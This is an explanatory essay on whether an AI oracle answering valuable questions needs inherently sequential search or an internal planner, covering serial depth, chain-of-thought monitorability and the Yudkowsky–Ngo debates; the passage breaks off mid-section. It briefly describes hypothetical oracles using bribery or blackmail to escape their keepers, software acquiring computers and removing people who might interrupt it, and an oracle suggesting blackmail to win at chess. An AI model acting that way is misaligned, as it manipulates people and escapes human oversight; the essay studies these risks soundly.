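# Do the most valuable questions for an AI oracle require inherently sequential search?

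## Background: oracles, search and chains of dependent steps

An AI oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. It doesn't send emails, run programs or control machines, and people decide what to do with its answers. Writers on the dangers of AI usually contrast an oracle with an agent, which acts in the world by itself to pursue a goal. According to *Oracle AI*, a glossary entry on LessWrong, a web forum that has hosted much of this discussion, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name.

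An early statement of the idea is *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. They assumed that AI could surpass human level, and that a much more capable system could steer the future according to goals its makers had got wrong. Because giving a machine reliably good goals had turned out to be very hard, they looked at limiting what it could do. An agent can act directly on a bad goal, but an oracle has to work through a reader, who can doubt the answer, test it or ignore it.

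They did not think this settled the matter. An oracle that understood people well enough might use feigned goodwill, bribery or blackmail to get its keepers to give it more control, or might give answers whose side effects led to its release. They concluded that an oracle may be safer than an unrestricted AI but is still potentially dangerous.

Another worry concerns how an oracle arrives at its answers. The most valuable answers are ones that no person has yet. Three common kinds are a new engineering design, such as a battery that charges in a minute; a long proof in mathematics; and a strategic plan, such as how a country should contain an epidemic. Each has many parts that have to fit together. Some people argue that no system could produce such answers without planning internally as an agent does, in which case an oracle restricted to text output would still be an agent. Whether they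 are right depends on what kind of computation the answers require.

### Heuristics and search

A heuristic is a learned rule of thumb that answers a question without comparing alternatives at the time. Search means generating candidate answers or steps, scoring them, and keeping the best.

Suppose a cashier has to hand over 6 cents in as few coins as possible, using coins worth 1, 3 and 4 cents. A sensible heuristic is to repeatedly take the largest coin that doesn't exceed the amount left, which gives three coins (4 + 1 + 1). A cashier who searches instead lists all four possibilities (4 + 1 + 1, 3 + 3, 3 + 1 + 1 + 1, and six single cents), counts the coins in each, and hands over two 3s. With American coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 cents, the heuristic gives the smallest number of coins for every amount, so a cashier who had used only those coins would have no reason to doubt it.

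Planning is search over sequences of actions, where the score of a sequence is the outcome the planner predicts from it. A chess player who thinks "if I take the pawn, she takes my bishop" is planning. Heuristics and planning combine well. In the board game Hex, where two players compete to link opposite sides of the board, a trained neural network can propose a good move immediately, and a program can also use that network to explore many possible continuations before it moves. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) presents data from such an experiment: more exploration gave stronger play at every level of training, and the program reached perfect play only when it searched during the game. Hex suits this method because a program can compute exactly who has won, whereas a planner dealing with an epidemic has no such exact test.

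The amount of computing a problem takes and the length of its chain of dependent steps are separate quantities. Search can often be done in parallel. For example, four cashiers could each count one of the four coin combinations and then compare results. A long chain of steps also need not involve any search. A letter carrier tracing someone through a series of forwarding addresses never has to choose between houses, but she has to visit the second house before she can go to the third.

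### Work and serial depth

Computer scientists call the total number of computing steps in a task its work. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with Sudoku, in which every row, column and 3×3 box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. In an easy puzzle, the starting digits settle many of the blanks immediately, so several people could fill them in at once. In a hard puzzle, the solver has to work out one blank before the next becomes clear. Liu and colleagues compare many easy puzzles with a single hard one that takes the same total computation. The hard puzzle has more depth, meaning a longer chain of dependent steps, so only the easy puzzles go faster with more people.

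They add that no algorithm can shortcut the hard puzzle, which is a little too strong. If 20 blanks remained, with two possible digits for each, then 2²⁰ people (about a million) could each test one way of filling them all, and one of them would find the solution almost at once. With 50 such blanks it would take more than 10¹⁵ people. Parallel search can replace sequential steps, but the number of people needed doubles with every blank. Liu and colleagues describe the same exponential trade-off for neural networks. This is why an inherently sequential problem is defined as one whose serial depth no feasible number of parallel processors can make small. Complexity theorists have formal classes of problems that make "feasible" precise.

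A simple rule connects the two quantities. With p processors, a task needs at most about

work/p + depth

steps. To see why, sort the task into rounds, so that each round contains the steps whose inputs are ready once the earlier rounds are over. The number of rounds is the depth. If a round contains w steps, p processors finish it in w/p turns, rounded up, which is at most w/p + 1. Add up all the rounds and the first terms come to work/p, while the extra 1s come to the depth.

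Here is the rule applied to two tasks that each take a million steps of work.

| | Depth | Steps with 100 processors | Steps with 10,000 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide task | 100 | 10,100 | 200 |
| Deep task | 500,000 | 510,000 | 500,100 |

A hundred times more processors makes the wide task about fifty times faster and the deep one about 2% faster. A chain can't be finished in fewer steps than it has links. A single processor would need a million steps for the deep task, and because of this limit, no amount of hardware can do it more than twice as fast as that. Buying more chips therefore helps an oracle's owner with wide questions but does very little for deep ones.

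### Where the chain of steps can lie

The systems that people now use as oracles are mostly large language models, neural networks that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the network passes numbers through a stack of layers. A huge number of operations within a layer can run in parallel, but each layer needs the results of the layer below. One pass through the network therefore has a limited number of steps that must happen in sequence, which depends mainly on how many layers the developers built. A one-pass answer comes from a single pass, with no written reasoning.

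Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, break a neural network down into elementary operations on one or two numbers and measure the longest path from input to output. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, since processors can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. A toy network with one input, two layers of four units and one output takes 9 steps. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bounds range from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. The largest model uses each parameter roughly once for each word it produces, which comes to something like 27 billion multiplications. Its longest chain of dependent steps is under 12,000, so most of those multiplications can happen in parallel.

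It also gets deeper only slowly as models grow. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, who count in nearly the same way, give an approximate formula for a standard network:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂(width) + log₂(length) + 17)

Width is how many numbers the network keeps for each word, length is how many words it is reading, and both logarithms are rounded up. With 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a length of 131,072, the depth is 60 × 82 = 4,920. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the work but raises the depth by about 5%, to 5,160. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Among open models that reason in ordinary text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, and found that depth has grown little in recent years.

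However, a developer can send the numbers through the same layers more than once. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reported that OpenAI had done this in part of its Astra model. Sheffield and colleagues note that the company's chief scientist replied that the depth of its leading models, Astra included, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Looping therefore seems to have raised the limit on one pass only modestly so far, though many loops would raise it a great deal.

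Developers have added most of their depth elsewhere, by having models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each word the network produces becomes part of the input to its next pass, which starts again at the bottom layer, so each word can depend on the words before it. If a pass is 5,000 steps deep, a thousand words of reasoning can make a chain of up to 5 million steps. The real chain will usually be shorter, since many of the words will not depend on the ones just before them. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues observe in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that a standard network can carry results from its later layers back to its earlier ones only by writing them out, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues adopt this observation. If a task has a long enough chain of dependent steps, some of the reasoning therefore has to appear in words.

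The chain of dependent steps that produces an answer may also lie outside the text. For a proof with 300 intermediate results, each relying on the one before, the chain could lie in any of four places.

- Inside one pass: the network finds the whole argument in a single run through its layers.
- In written reasoning: the model writes out one result after another and then gives its answer.
- In software that calls the model repeatedly: a program asks for one result at a time, has a proof assistant (software that verifies proofs mechanically) test it, and includes the accepted results in the next question.
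- In people: a mathematician asks for a result, reads it, thinks, and decides what to ask next.

Search can also happen in any of these places. Outside search is search that people or software do by calling the oracle many times, rather than search within a single answer.

The leading systems of late 2026 rely heavily on long written reasoning and on groups of agents. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for customers' hardest projects, and its *GPT-6.2* documentation points developers to a setting for reasoning effort and a guide to running several agents together. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that much of its models' ability comes from verbalized reasoning, but that they are also becoming much smarter without it.

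The phrase "inside the oracle" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean inside one pass, where the computation consists of numbers that people cannot easily read and the layers limit the length of the chain. It can also mean anywhere between the question and the answer, including in written reasoning. For the same system, the longest chain may be a few thousand steps in the first sense and several million in the second. A user who sees only the final answer cannot tell the two apart.

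Sheffield and colleagues count agents that write to each other as a single AI system, and exclude the people and computer tools that the system consults. They restart their count of dependent steps at each written word because they are interested in reasoning that nobody can read. Someone worried about an oracle with plans of its own might reasonably draw the line elsewhere, and would get a different answer about today's models. If written reasoning counts as internal, a capable oracle that searches within itself already exists, and much of its search is in text. If only a single pass through the model counts, the claim that valuable answers need an inner planner is much stronger, because the planning must then happen within a few thousand layered steps, however much the model writes down and however often people or programs call it. The dispute depends largely on which of these claims people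 have in mind.

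## The view that valuable answers need a planner inside the oracle

Most people who hold this view formed it before language models reasoned at length in text. By "inside" they meant anywhere between the question and the answer, so their claim covers written reasoning as well as a single pass through a network. None of them sets out the whole argument in one place, so the version below combines points from several writers and puts the argument in its strongest form.

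1. The most valuable questions name an outcome that people want, such as a battery that charges in a minute, without naming the steps that lead to it. (Search)
2. Learned rules of thumb can't cover all the situations that such questions raise, so whoever answers has to generate candidates, predict what each would lead to, and keep the best. (Search)
3. When the candidates are actions or experiments, choosing among them by their predicted results is planning. (Search)
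4. Many candidates come into view only after someone has worked through earlier ones, so the work forms a long chain that extra processors can't shorten much. (Serial depth)
5. The system that gives the answer has to do this work itself, because people can't do it and would slow the system down if they took part. (Search and serial depth, since it places both inside the oracle)

Conclusion: an oracle that can answer the most valuable questions contains a planner.

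### A tool that already searches

The view took shape in an argument over whether a highly capable AI would be an agent. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a criticism of a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He complained that the institute assumed a highly capable AI would be an agent. He thought it could instead be a tool, like Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each one by things like distance and traffic, and displays the best. The driver can then change the settings or ignore the suggestion.

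Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would most increase some quantity P, given a data set D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool displays A with its likely consequences and some other actions that score well. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the execution, so he argued that they could leave the execution out.

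This picture already includes a search inside the tool. Karnofsky tentatively suggested that intelligence by its nature involves considering several actions and scoring them before carrying any out. But he didn't think that a program that did this had a goal of its own or any reason to trick its user.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered the same year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He pointed out that Karnofsky's calculation, written as a program, looped over every possible action, which no computer can do for an interesting problem. Google Maps doesn't check every route, and Yudkowsky said he would build a route planner around A* search. This textbook method extends the most promising partial routes first, judging each by the distance covered plus an estimate of the distance left. Faster versions of A* guarantee only that the route is within a known factor of the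 best one. The route therefore depends on the search method as well as the driver's request.

Yudkowsky's harder example was the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can work out what a sequence of turns will do to a cube, but nobody has a perfect way to measure how many turns separate a scrambled cube from a solved one. There are 18 possible turns at each move, so there are about 10²⁵ sequences of 20 moves. A computer that tested a billion sequences a second would take about 400 million years to test them all. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. They succeeded by studying the structure of the puzzle and inventing new algorithms. Yudkowsky concluded that an oracle able to beat humanity's best solutions would have to be able to do original computer science research and write its own code.

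He expected an oracle and an agent to be much more alike inside than outside. Both would need a model of the world, a grasp of what the user wants, and a way to pick a good plan without trying them all. An oracle would also need a way to explain the plan to its user. He called these parts "magical", meaning that nobody had yet described how they would work.

Bostrom took up the question in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), which compares oracles and tools with systems that carry out commands or act freely in the world. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, he thought that anyone able to make a good oracle could probably make a generally capable AI too. He made his own addition to the argument: if a programmer writes down what counts as success and leaves the software to find a solution, sophisticated software might begin by planning the search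 itself, including where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computers. Bostrom worried that such a plan could start with acquiring more computers and getting rid of people who might interrupt. He thought tools versatile enough to replace agents "may need to deploy extremely powerful internal search and planning processes", and that agent-like behaviour could then appear without anyone having designed it.

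The word "may" matters in that sentence because Bostrom's worry applies to software that chooses how to search, and some search software doesn't. A*, for example, follows a fixed rule about which route to extend next, and running it longer doesn't change the rule.

### Why fixed rules run out

None of this explains why an oracle couldn't get by on learned rules of thumb, with little or no search. Yudkowsky debated that with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in a long text conversation in September 2021. Ngo thought people might build systems that understood the world much better than humans do while being much less like agents. Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any of his replies as his main argument, because he chooses what to say according to what the other person doubts. The replies below are therefore a selection and are not ranked.

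In one reply, Yudkowsky described the kind of problem he had in mind. An input x leads to a result R(x), a function S scores results, and the problem is to find an x for which S(R(x)) is high. For the battery, x is a recipe, R(x) is what happens when someone builds it and plugs it in, and S is higher when it charges faster. He used these abstract terms hoping that people would recognise the pattern even in things that don't look like planners. He said he would have learned something very new about intelligence if problems he saw as searches of this kind turned out not to be.

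Ngo offered eyesight as a counterexample, since the visual cortex doesn't seem to search for anything when it recognises objects. Yudkowsky agreed that it might not, but replied that no animal consists only of a visual cortex. A cat that sees a mouse moves its limbs to catch it. If the cat starts from a different place, it makes different movements and still catches the mouse. Something in the whole cat is, in effect, finding movements that lead to that result.

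Yudkowsky didn't claim that cats imagine plans. On his account, a cat that misses a mouse gets small adjustments all over its brain, and it looks up the adjusted patterns the next time it hunts. The lookups work together because past failures shaped all of them toward the same end. The cat hunts by heuristics, and most of the search that produced them happened earlier, through evolution and practice. Yudkowsky added that humans also search through imagined plans, and he gave this as part of the reason humans have spaceships and cats don't. The human case is more relevant to oracles because it involves search at the moment someone needs an answer.

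Yudkowsky also compared a hunter-gatherer with a book of regulations. He suggested that people write regulations because they don't trust an official to reason honestly from a goal, so they do the reasoning in advance and hand over the rules. But in a complicated world, even a simple goal calls for different behaviour in different situations, and a book that worked would need an unmanageable number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that". Someone who can observe the situation, model it and search for a good action doesn't need those rules.

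The coin problem from the background section shows how quickly such a book can grow. For one currency, listing the fewest coins for every amount from 1 to 100 cents takes 100 entries. There are 156,849 possible currencies with a 1-cent coin and three other coins worth up to 100 cents, so a book covering all of them needs about 15.7 million entries. With a fifth coin, it needs 376 million. A cashier who searches can follow the same short instruction in every currency, but does more work at each sale.

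A rule of thumb can replace many entries in the book, as "take the largest coin that fits" does for making change in American money. Ngo's side disagrees about how far learning can compress the book this way.

Gillen and Barnett (2024) made a similar case about scientific research, considering projects on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. In such projects, people can describe success but not the steps toward it, very few of the possible courses of action succeed, and the obstacles are new and unlike one another. A system could prepare a response to every possible obstacle beforehand or work out responses as obstacles arose. If a project ran into fifty of a million possible obstacles, the first method would require solving a million problems and the second only fifty. The first method would also fail on any kind of obstacle the preparation had missed.

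They concluded that a system capable of this research would be approximately consequentialist, meaning that it chooses actions for the outcomes they lead to. They made the idea precise with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Write a for the system's early actions, s for a stretch of later states of the world, and g for the system's internal representation of its goal. The goal is consequentialist if

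I(a ; g | s) ≤ ε

for some small number ε. Once an observer knows how things turned out, the actions tell her almost nothing more about whether the system reached its goal. Checkmate in chess passes this test, since a look at the final board settles whether a player has achieved it. "Never tell a lie" fails it, because a lie may leave no trace in the final state. Gillen and Barnett allowed that a capable system could have rules of this second kind as well, and that it needn't pursue its goals perfectly.

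Yudkowsky argued to Ngo that training would produce a general planner rather than a large collection of separate tricks because hard problems contain many subproblems, and a few patterns that work across all of them are easier to find than a separate solution for each. He doubted that training ever larger versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would be enough, though he said he could be wrong. One reason was that nobody could simply run GPT-3 with a deeper search, as people could with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Developers have since given language models something close to that, with settings that control how long a model reasons before it answers. Models answer hard questions better when given this extra computation, which is some evidence for his view. But a model can use the computation to check its work or follow a single line of argument as well as to compare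 plans, so the benefit doesn't show that the model contains a planner.

### Experiments, and the order of steps

Yudkowsky granted that a machine might prove theorems at a superhuman level without being an agent. When Ngo asked about scientific problems more generally, Yudkowsky replied that they often require someone to think up experiments, and that this is planning. The experimenter searches for a setup whose results will differ depending on which hypothesis is true.

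Suppose a battery loses capacity after a few hundred charges, either because the liquid inside is breaking down or because one of the electrodes is cracking. An oracle could suggest running the battery hot, but if heat speeds up both processes, the result won't distinguish them. Replacing the liquid is a better experiment, because the capacity should come back in the first case and stay low in the second. To recommend this, the oracle has to predict the result of each experiment, and an agent in a laboratory would make the same calculation before running one. Yudkowsky thought a system that only analyses data it had no part in producing was meaningfully less dangerous than one that designs experiments, though perhaps still more dangerous than one confined to mathematics. *Tools versus agents*, a LessWrong post from the time of the Karnofsky exchange, makes the related claim that tools work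 very well for finding a route between towns, but an agent is much more useful for complex plans that involve research and experiments.

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that a system that can act will outperform one that can't, even at purely intellectual tasks, partly because it can choose each piece of data based on what it has already learned.

Suppose engineers have a list of 1,000,000 charging currents in ascending order and want to find the lowest one that makes a new battery overheat. Each test shows whether the battery overheats at one current. Testing the current in the middle of the list rules out half of the candidates, testing the middle of what remains rules out half of those, and so on. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, twenty tests are enough.

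If the engineers had to choose all twenty tests in advance, the best they could do is space them evenly. The tests would divide the list into 21 stretches of about 47,600 currents each, and the engineers would learn which stretch contained the threshold. To be sure of finding it exactly with tests chosen in advance, they would need 999,999 of them.

Between these extremes, they can run several tests at once and then choose the next batch. A round of m tests divides the remaining range into m + 1 intervals, so r rounds can identify one value among (m + 1)ʳ.

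| Rounds, one after another | Tests in each round | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 2 | 999 | 1,998 |
| 3 | 99 | 297 |
| 6 | 9 | 54 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 |

The project's serial depth, counted in experiments, is the number of rounds, and its work is the total number of tests. With 999 test benches, the engineers could finish in two rounds instead of twenty, but they would run about a hundred times as many tests. Finishing in one round would multiply the number of tests by another 500.

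According to Gwern, on simple problems like this one, the number of examples needed to reduce the error to ε is proportional to 1/ε when the examples are fixed or random, and to log(1/ε) when the learner chooses each one based on earlier results. Adaptive choice helps less on most problems. In the experiments Gwern cited that estimate several quantities at once, it can improve on an even split of the samples by 50% or more, which is useful but far less than the reduction from a million tests to twenty.

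Gillen and Barnett argued that research as a whole has long chains of this sort, since each discovery opens up work that nobody could have started before. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained how nerve cells fire by placing electrodes inside a nerve fibre, which they could do only because someone had noticed that certain squid have unusually thick ones. In mathematics, Newton and Leibniz connected integration with differentiation in the 17th century, but Bernhard Riemann could not define the integral rigorously until the 19th, after others had worked out the theory of limits. These cases show the order in which people made their discoveries, but they are weaker evidence that no other or shorter order was possible.

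### Whether the search has to be in the oracle

A critic can accept nearly all of this and still deny that the oracle needs a planner. The arguments about regulations, experiments and thresholds give reasons to think that someone or something has to search, often in a particular order, but they don't show that the search has to happen inside the oracle.

The engineers looking for the overheating current could do the halving themselves. They would ask an oracle whether the battery overheats at one current, write down the answer, and pick the next current by a one-sentence rule. The oracle would need to know a lot about batteries, but it wouldn't need to plan, or even to know that the questions formed a series. The Rubik's Cube result came from a similar arrangement, in which researchers supplied ideas and a computer cluster ran the programs they wrote. The cat's search mostly happened before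 the hunt. In the history of the integral, many people carried out the chain of steps over about two centuries.

Part of what Yudkowsky said supports the critic. When Ngo asked whether a planning system could avoid being consequentialist, Yudkowsky replied that the word applied to the work rather than to whatever does it, and that a time machine with no thoughts could do the work. He was warning about powerful plans wherever they come from, which is a separate question. But if a mindless time machine could do the work, so could a group of people, some software and an oracle, with most of the search outside the oracle.

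Defenders of the view can reply that people slow the search down. Gwern appealed to Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a process can get when only part of it improves. If people account for half the time a process takes, a faster machine can never make it run more than twice as fast. This matters a great deal in stock trading, Gwern's example. It matters much less if each battery test takes a week, because an engineer who spends an hour reading the result and choosing the next test adds under 1% to the time. Where a program can check a candidate in a thousandth of a second, a person would be too slow, but another program can pass results between the checking program and the oracle, so the oracle still doesn't need a planner inside it.

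Gillen and Barnett had a better reply. To direct a system's research, a person has to understand both the problem and the gaps in the system's knowledge. In a field she doesn't understand, the work will go little faster than it would without the system. If she instead lets the oracle tell her what to try next and approves each suggestion, the oracle is choosing the experiments and she is only passing its choices along.

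The reply holds only if there is no simpler way to choose the next step. The engineers searching for the overheating current had a simpler rule and needed no help to follow it. Nobody has a rule like that for curing cancer, so the fifth premise depends on whether people and ordinary software can choose good questions without one.

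## The view that learned knowledge can stand in for a planner

One can also reject the argument's second premise, that learned rules of thumb can't cover all the situations that valuable questions raise. On this view, training can give an oracle such broad and deep knowledge that it needs little or no planning when a question arrives. Ngo defended a version of this view against Yudkowsky in 2021, starting from how people became able to do science.

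### Brains that evolved for other things

When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what it would take to build a machine as good as Einstein, Ngo argued that evolution had optimised human brains very little for science. Our ancestors had to survive and compete for control of their tribes, and a talent for physics arose by accident. He concluded that a machine at Einstein's level in science should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

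Ngo also thought that people are more agentic than a scientific machine would need to be. Genes carry very little knowledge, so each child has to work out again what its parents already knew. He thought that without this limit people would be much worse at unfamiliar tasks. Copies of a neural network keep everything it learned in training.

Yudkowsky accepted these facts about human history and agreed, in a broad sense, that science was easier than taking over the world. But he warned that anyone who didn't know what the two have in common would overestimate how far a machine could get in one without the other. He compared this to driving, where nobody can train a system to drive red cars well but not blue ones.

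### Ngo's substitution test

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased dialogue between its writer and the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, defends Yudkowsky's side. In it, Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. He argues that most plans near the top involve acquiring resources, and that most ways of doing so are bad for people because human values are complicated and easy to violate. The danger therefore comes from searching for a plan that works, and an oracle would probably find a harmful one even if it left people to carry it out.

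Ngo replied in the comments by asking readers to replace "cure cancer" throughout the argument with each of these tasks:

- A: win a chess game against a grandmaster
- B: write a Shakespeare-level poem
- C: solve the Riemann hypothesis (a 19th-century conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out)
- D: found a billion-dollar company
- E: cure cancer
- F: found a ten-trillion-dollar company
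- G: take over the USA
- H: solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend)
- I: take over the galaxy

Ngo thought the argument clearly failed for chess and very likely failed for the poem, and he guessed it failed for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to concede it for the galaxy. But the argument has the same structure in every case, so something else has to explain why it should work for cancer and not for chess. A human would need a lot of agency to cure cancer. But humans are so poorly adapted to abstract thinking that chess programs beat them easily, and Ngo asked why a system less agentic than a human couldn't also beat them at curing cancer.

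One commenter suggested that what matters is how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the rest of the world. A safe system could probably solve the Riemann hypothesis, which is hard but isolated, but not start a billion-dollar company, which is hard and involves dealing with everyone else. This fits most people's intuitions about the list, but someone replied that it doesn't explain why danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

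Others thought that even chess was safe only because chess programs can output nothing but legal moves, which can't do much harm. If an oracle that knew about the rest of the world were asked for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster, it might advise the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid had gone, hinting that someone knew about his affair. Ngo agreed that a highly agentic AI would do undesirable things with almost any task, and said its behaviour was therefore little evidence about his own question, which was how agentic the first AI able to do each task would have to be. He compared this question to watching evolution and asking whether the first animals to take over the world would already have solved the Riemann hypothesis. Humans hadn't, because their intelligence is general but better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics.

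A more technical objection was that no one can write a complete plan in advance for a complicated world. Suppose a project needs 20 experiments in a row, each with three possible results, and the best next experiment depends on all the results so far. A complete plan would have to specify about 1.7 billion experiments ((3²⁰ − 1)/2), of which the laboratory would carry out 20. Including a reasoner that looks at each result and decides what to do next is far more practical. The commenter concluded that an oracle asked for such a plan would either find none, run out of time or memory, recommend running a reasoner, or ask for each new observation and reply with one action at a time. In the last two cases, people would have to make the reasoner or the oracle safe. The commenter granted that a cure for cancer might not need any of this if enough fast trial and error could find one.

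Ngo expected his line of reasoning to stop helping eventually, once systems become general enough to take over the world even though they are better at other things. He hoped the first systems able to do groundbreaking science would come before then.

### What Yudkowsky conceded

In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky had already conceded that a "shallow mind" might be able to prove a hard theorem. He imagined aliens who would hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a computer-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about the prime factors of two numbers and their sum. People could then try, he said, to build a system that memorised huge numbers of fairly shallow proof patterns by playing against itself. It would never understand mathematics as deeply as humans do, but would make up for that with "sheer width of memory and sheer depth of search". He wasn't sure this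 would work, but his understanding of intelligence didn't rule it out.

The shallow mind does search. Yudkowsky conceded that it might not need a general ability to plan, but he did not concede that learned patterns alone would be enough. Ngo had in mind a more ambitious system that understood mathematics more deeply than people do and perhaps understood little else.

Another reason Yudkowsky doubted ever larger versions of GPT-3 was that he thought training had not reached deep enough patterns of problem-solving. Developers have since built far more capable models, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November 2026. The proof supports Ngo's guess about task C, but it is much weaker evidence about cancer or companies, because Yudkowsky had already made concessions about mathematics.

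Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, went over the debate again with Yudkowsky that November. Shah expected heuristics to become less shallow gradually until they produced the kind of plans Yudkowsky worried about, and he took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper break between heuristics and planning. If Shah is right, there may be no particular task on Ngo's list where learned knowledge stops being enough. Yudkowsky argued that a narrow system couldn't safely do alignment research, because the work itself was dangerously powerful whatever the method.

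### How training can replace search

People in the thread under Ngo's comment also argued about whether a perfect chess book could let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, for years the world's best player. One side pointed out that principles such as "capture toward the center" already cover many positions, and imagined a book with a hundred equally useful new ones. The other replied that a beginner would still have to see the captures and choose between conflicting principles, while Carlsen would calculate further ahead. Nobody can test that book, but researchers can measure how a program's results change as they vary how much it has learned and how much it calculates.

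Training replaces search by doing it in advance. A cashier who has once worked out that 6 cents takes two 3-cent coins can hand them over from then on without working it out again. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, does this on a huge scale. Its neural network proposes moves for a position, and a search explores what could follow from them and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the network to propose the better move immediately, so the next search starts from better proposals. After enough rounds, the network can respond at once to positions that used to need a long search.

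Researchers call using learned knowledge in place of search "amortising the search". Eric Jang, who built a strong Go program, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that he had always found it mysterious how ten neural network layers could stand in for such a deep search.

Jones (2021) measured the exchange rate with AlphaZero-style programs for Hex, using boards of different sizes. With ten times as much training, a program could play equally well with about a fifteenth as much search, down to the minimum of one position per move. In symbols, the search s needed for a given strength falls with the amount of training t roughly as

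s ∝ t^(−1.18)

where 1.18 is log 15 / log 10. At this rate, a program that examines 64 positions per move would need about 34 times as much training to play as well while examining one. That could be a good bargain for a program that plays many games, since its developers pay for the training once and for the search at every move.

Learned knowledge becomes a poorer substitute for search as play improves. In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson compared several ways of trading training for computation at answer time. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, they found that tree search allows a trade of up to 1.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 40, in each direction. This range shrinks to almost nothing near perfect performance. Jones's best programs matched perfect play by searching 64 positions per move, and no program in Liu and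 colleagues' Hex data played perfectly without search. The remaining mistakes are probably in unusual positions, where the good move breaks the patterns that work elsewhere.

Language models show a similar trade-off between training and computation at answer time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the charity Karnofsky criticised under an earlier name, compared models on GPQA-diamond, a set of very hard science questions. In its *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations needs 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times as many as a model with ten times the training needs for the same score (111,300). The similarity to Jones's figure is probably a coincidence, as a token of text and a Hex position are very different units. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* adds that such trade-offs usually work only within a few orders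 of magnitude.

Hex also differs from most valuable questions in that a program can play millions of games and find out exactly who won each one, which provides plenty of good searches to train on. An oracle can't practice curing cancer millions of times, so it would have to learn from related problems whose answers are easier to test. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagree in part about how well that knowledge would carry over.

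### What language models can do in one pass

Researchers can also measure learned knowledge more directly, by making a language model answer without any written reasoning.

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each answered the same questions twice, once with up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning and once with room for little more than the answer. On school maths problems that take two to eight steps, the largest model solved 94% with reasoning and 40% without. On a broad test of knowledge, it scored 84% with reasoning and 82% without. Across all three models, scores without reasoning were 54 to 68 percentage points lower on the two maths tests, but less than 5 points lower on the tests of knowledge and school science. The models may have seen some of the science questions in training, so those scores could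 overstate what they can work out in one pass.

Stronger models can connect a few facts without writing out intermediate steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86 and element 86 is radon, so a model has to find the age before it can identify the element.

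| Model | Two facts in a chain | Three facts in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On chains of four facts, every model was at or near chance. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain, because users can't switch off its reasoning and Greenblatt had to use a workaround and discard answers that came with reasoning. Greenblatt also found that models were better at adding up several separate facts than at chaining the same number of facts, as expected of a network that can do many steps in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. Appending the numbers from 1 to 300 to the question raised Gemini's score on three-fact chains from 18% to 34%. The numbers are irrelevant to the answer, but they give the network more places to compute in parallel.

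These tests mix recalling facts with linking them. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, isolated the linking with a puzzle that no rule of thumb can solve. The puzzle is like a map of several train lines of equal length that meet at one station. A model sees a shuffled list of which stations are next to each other, and the name of the last station on one line. It has to trace that line back to name the first stop after the shared station. Xu and colleagues counted a model as able to solve the puzzle at a given line length if it reliably beat guessing.

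A tiny network with 1.6 million parameters managed three steps, GPT-4o managed five after extra training on the puzzle, and GPT-5.4 managed seven with examples in its prompt and its reasoning turned off. Models that Xu and colleagues taught to write out each step solved lines of twenty steps after only 20 rounds of training.

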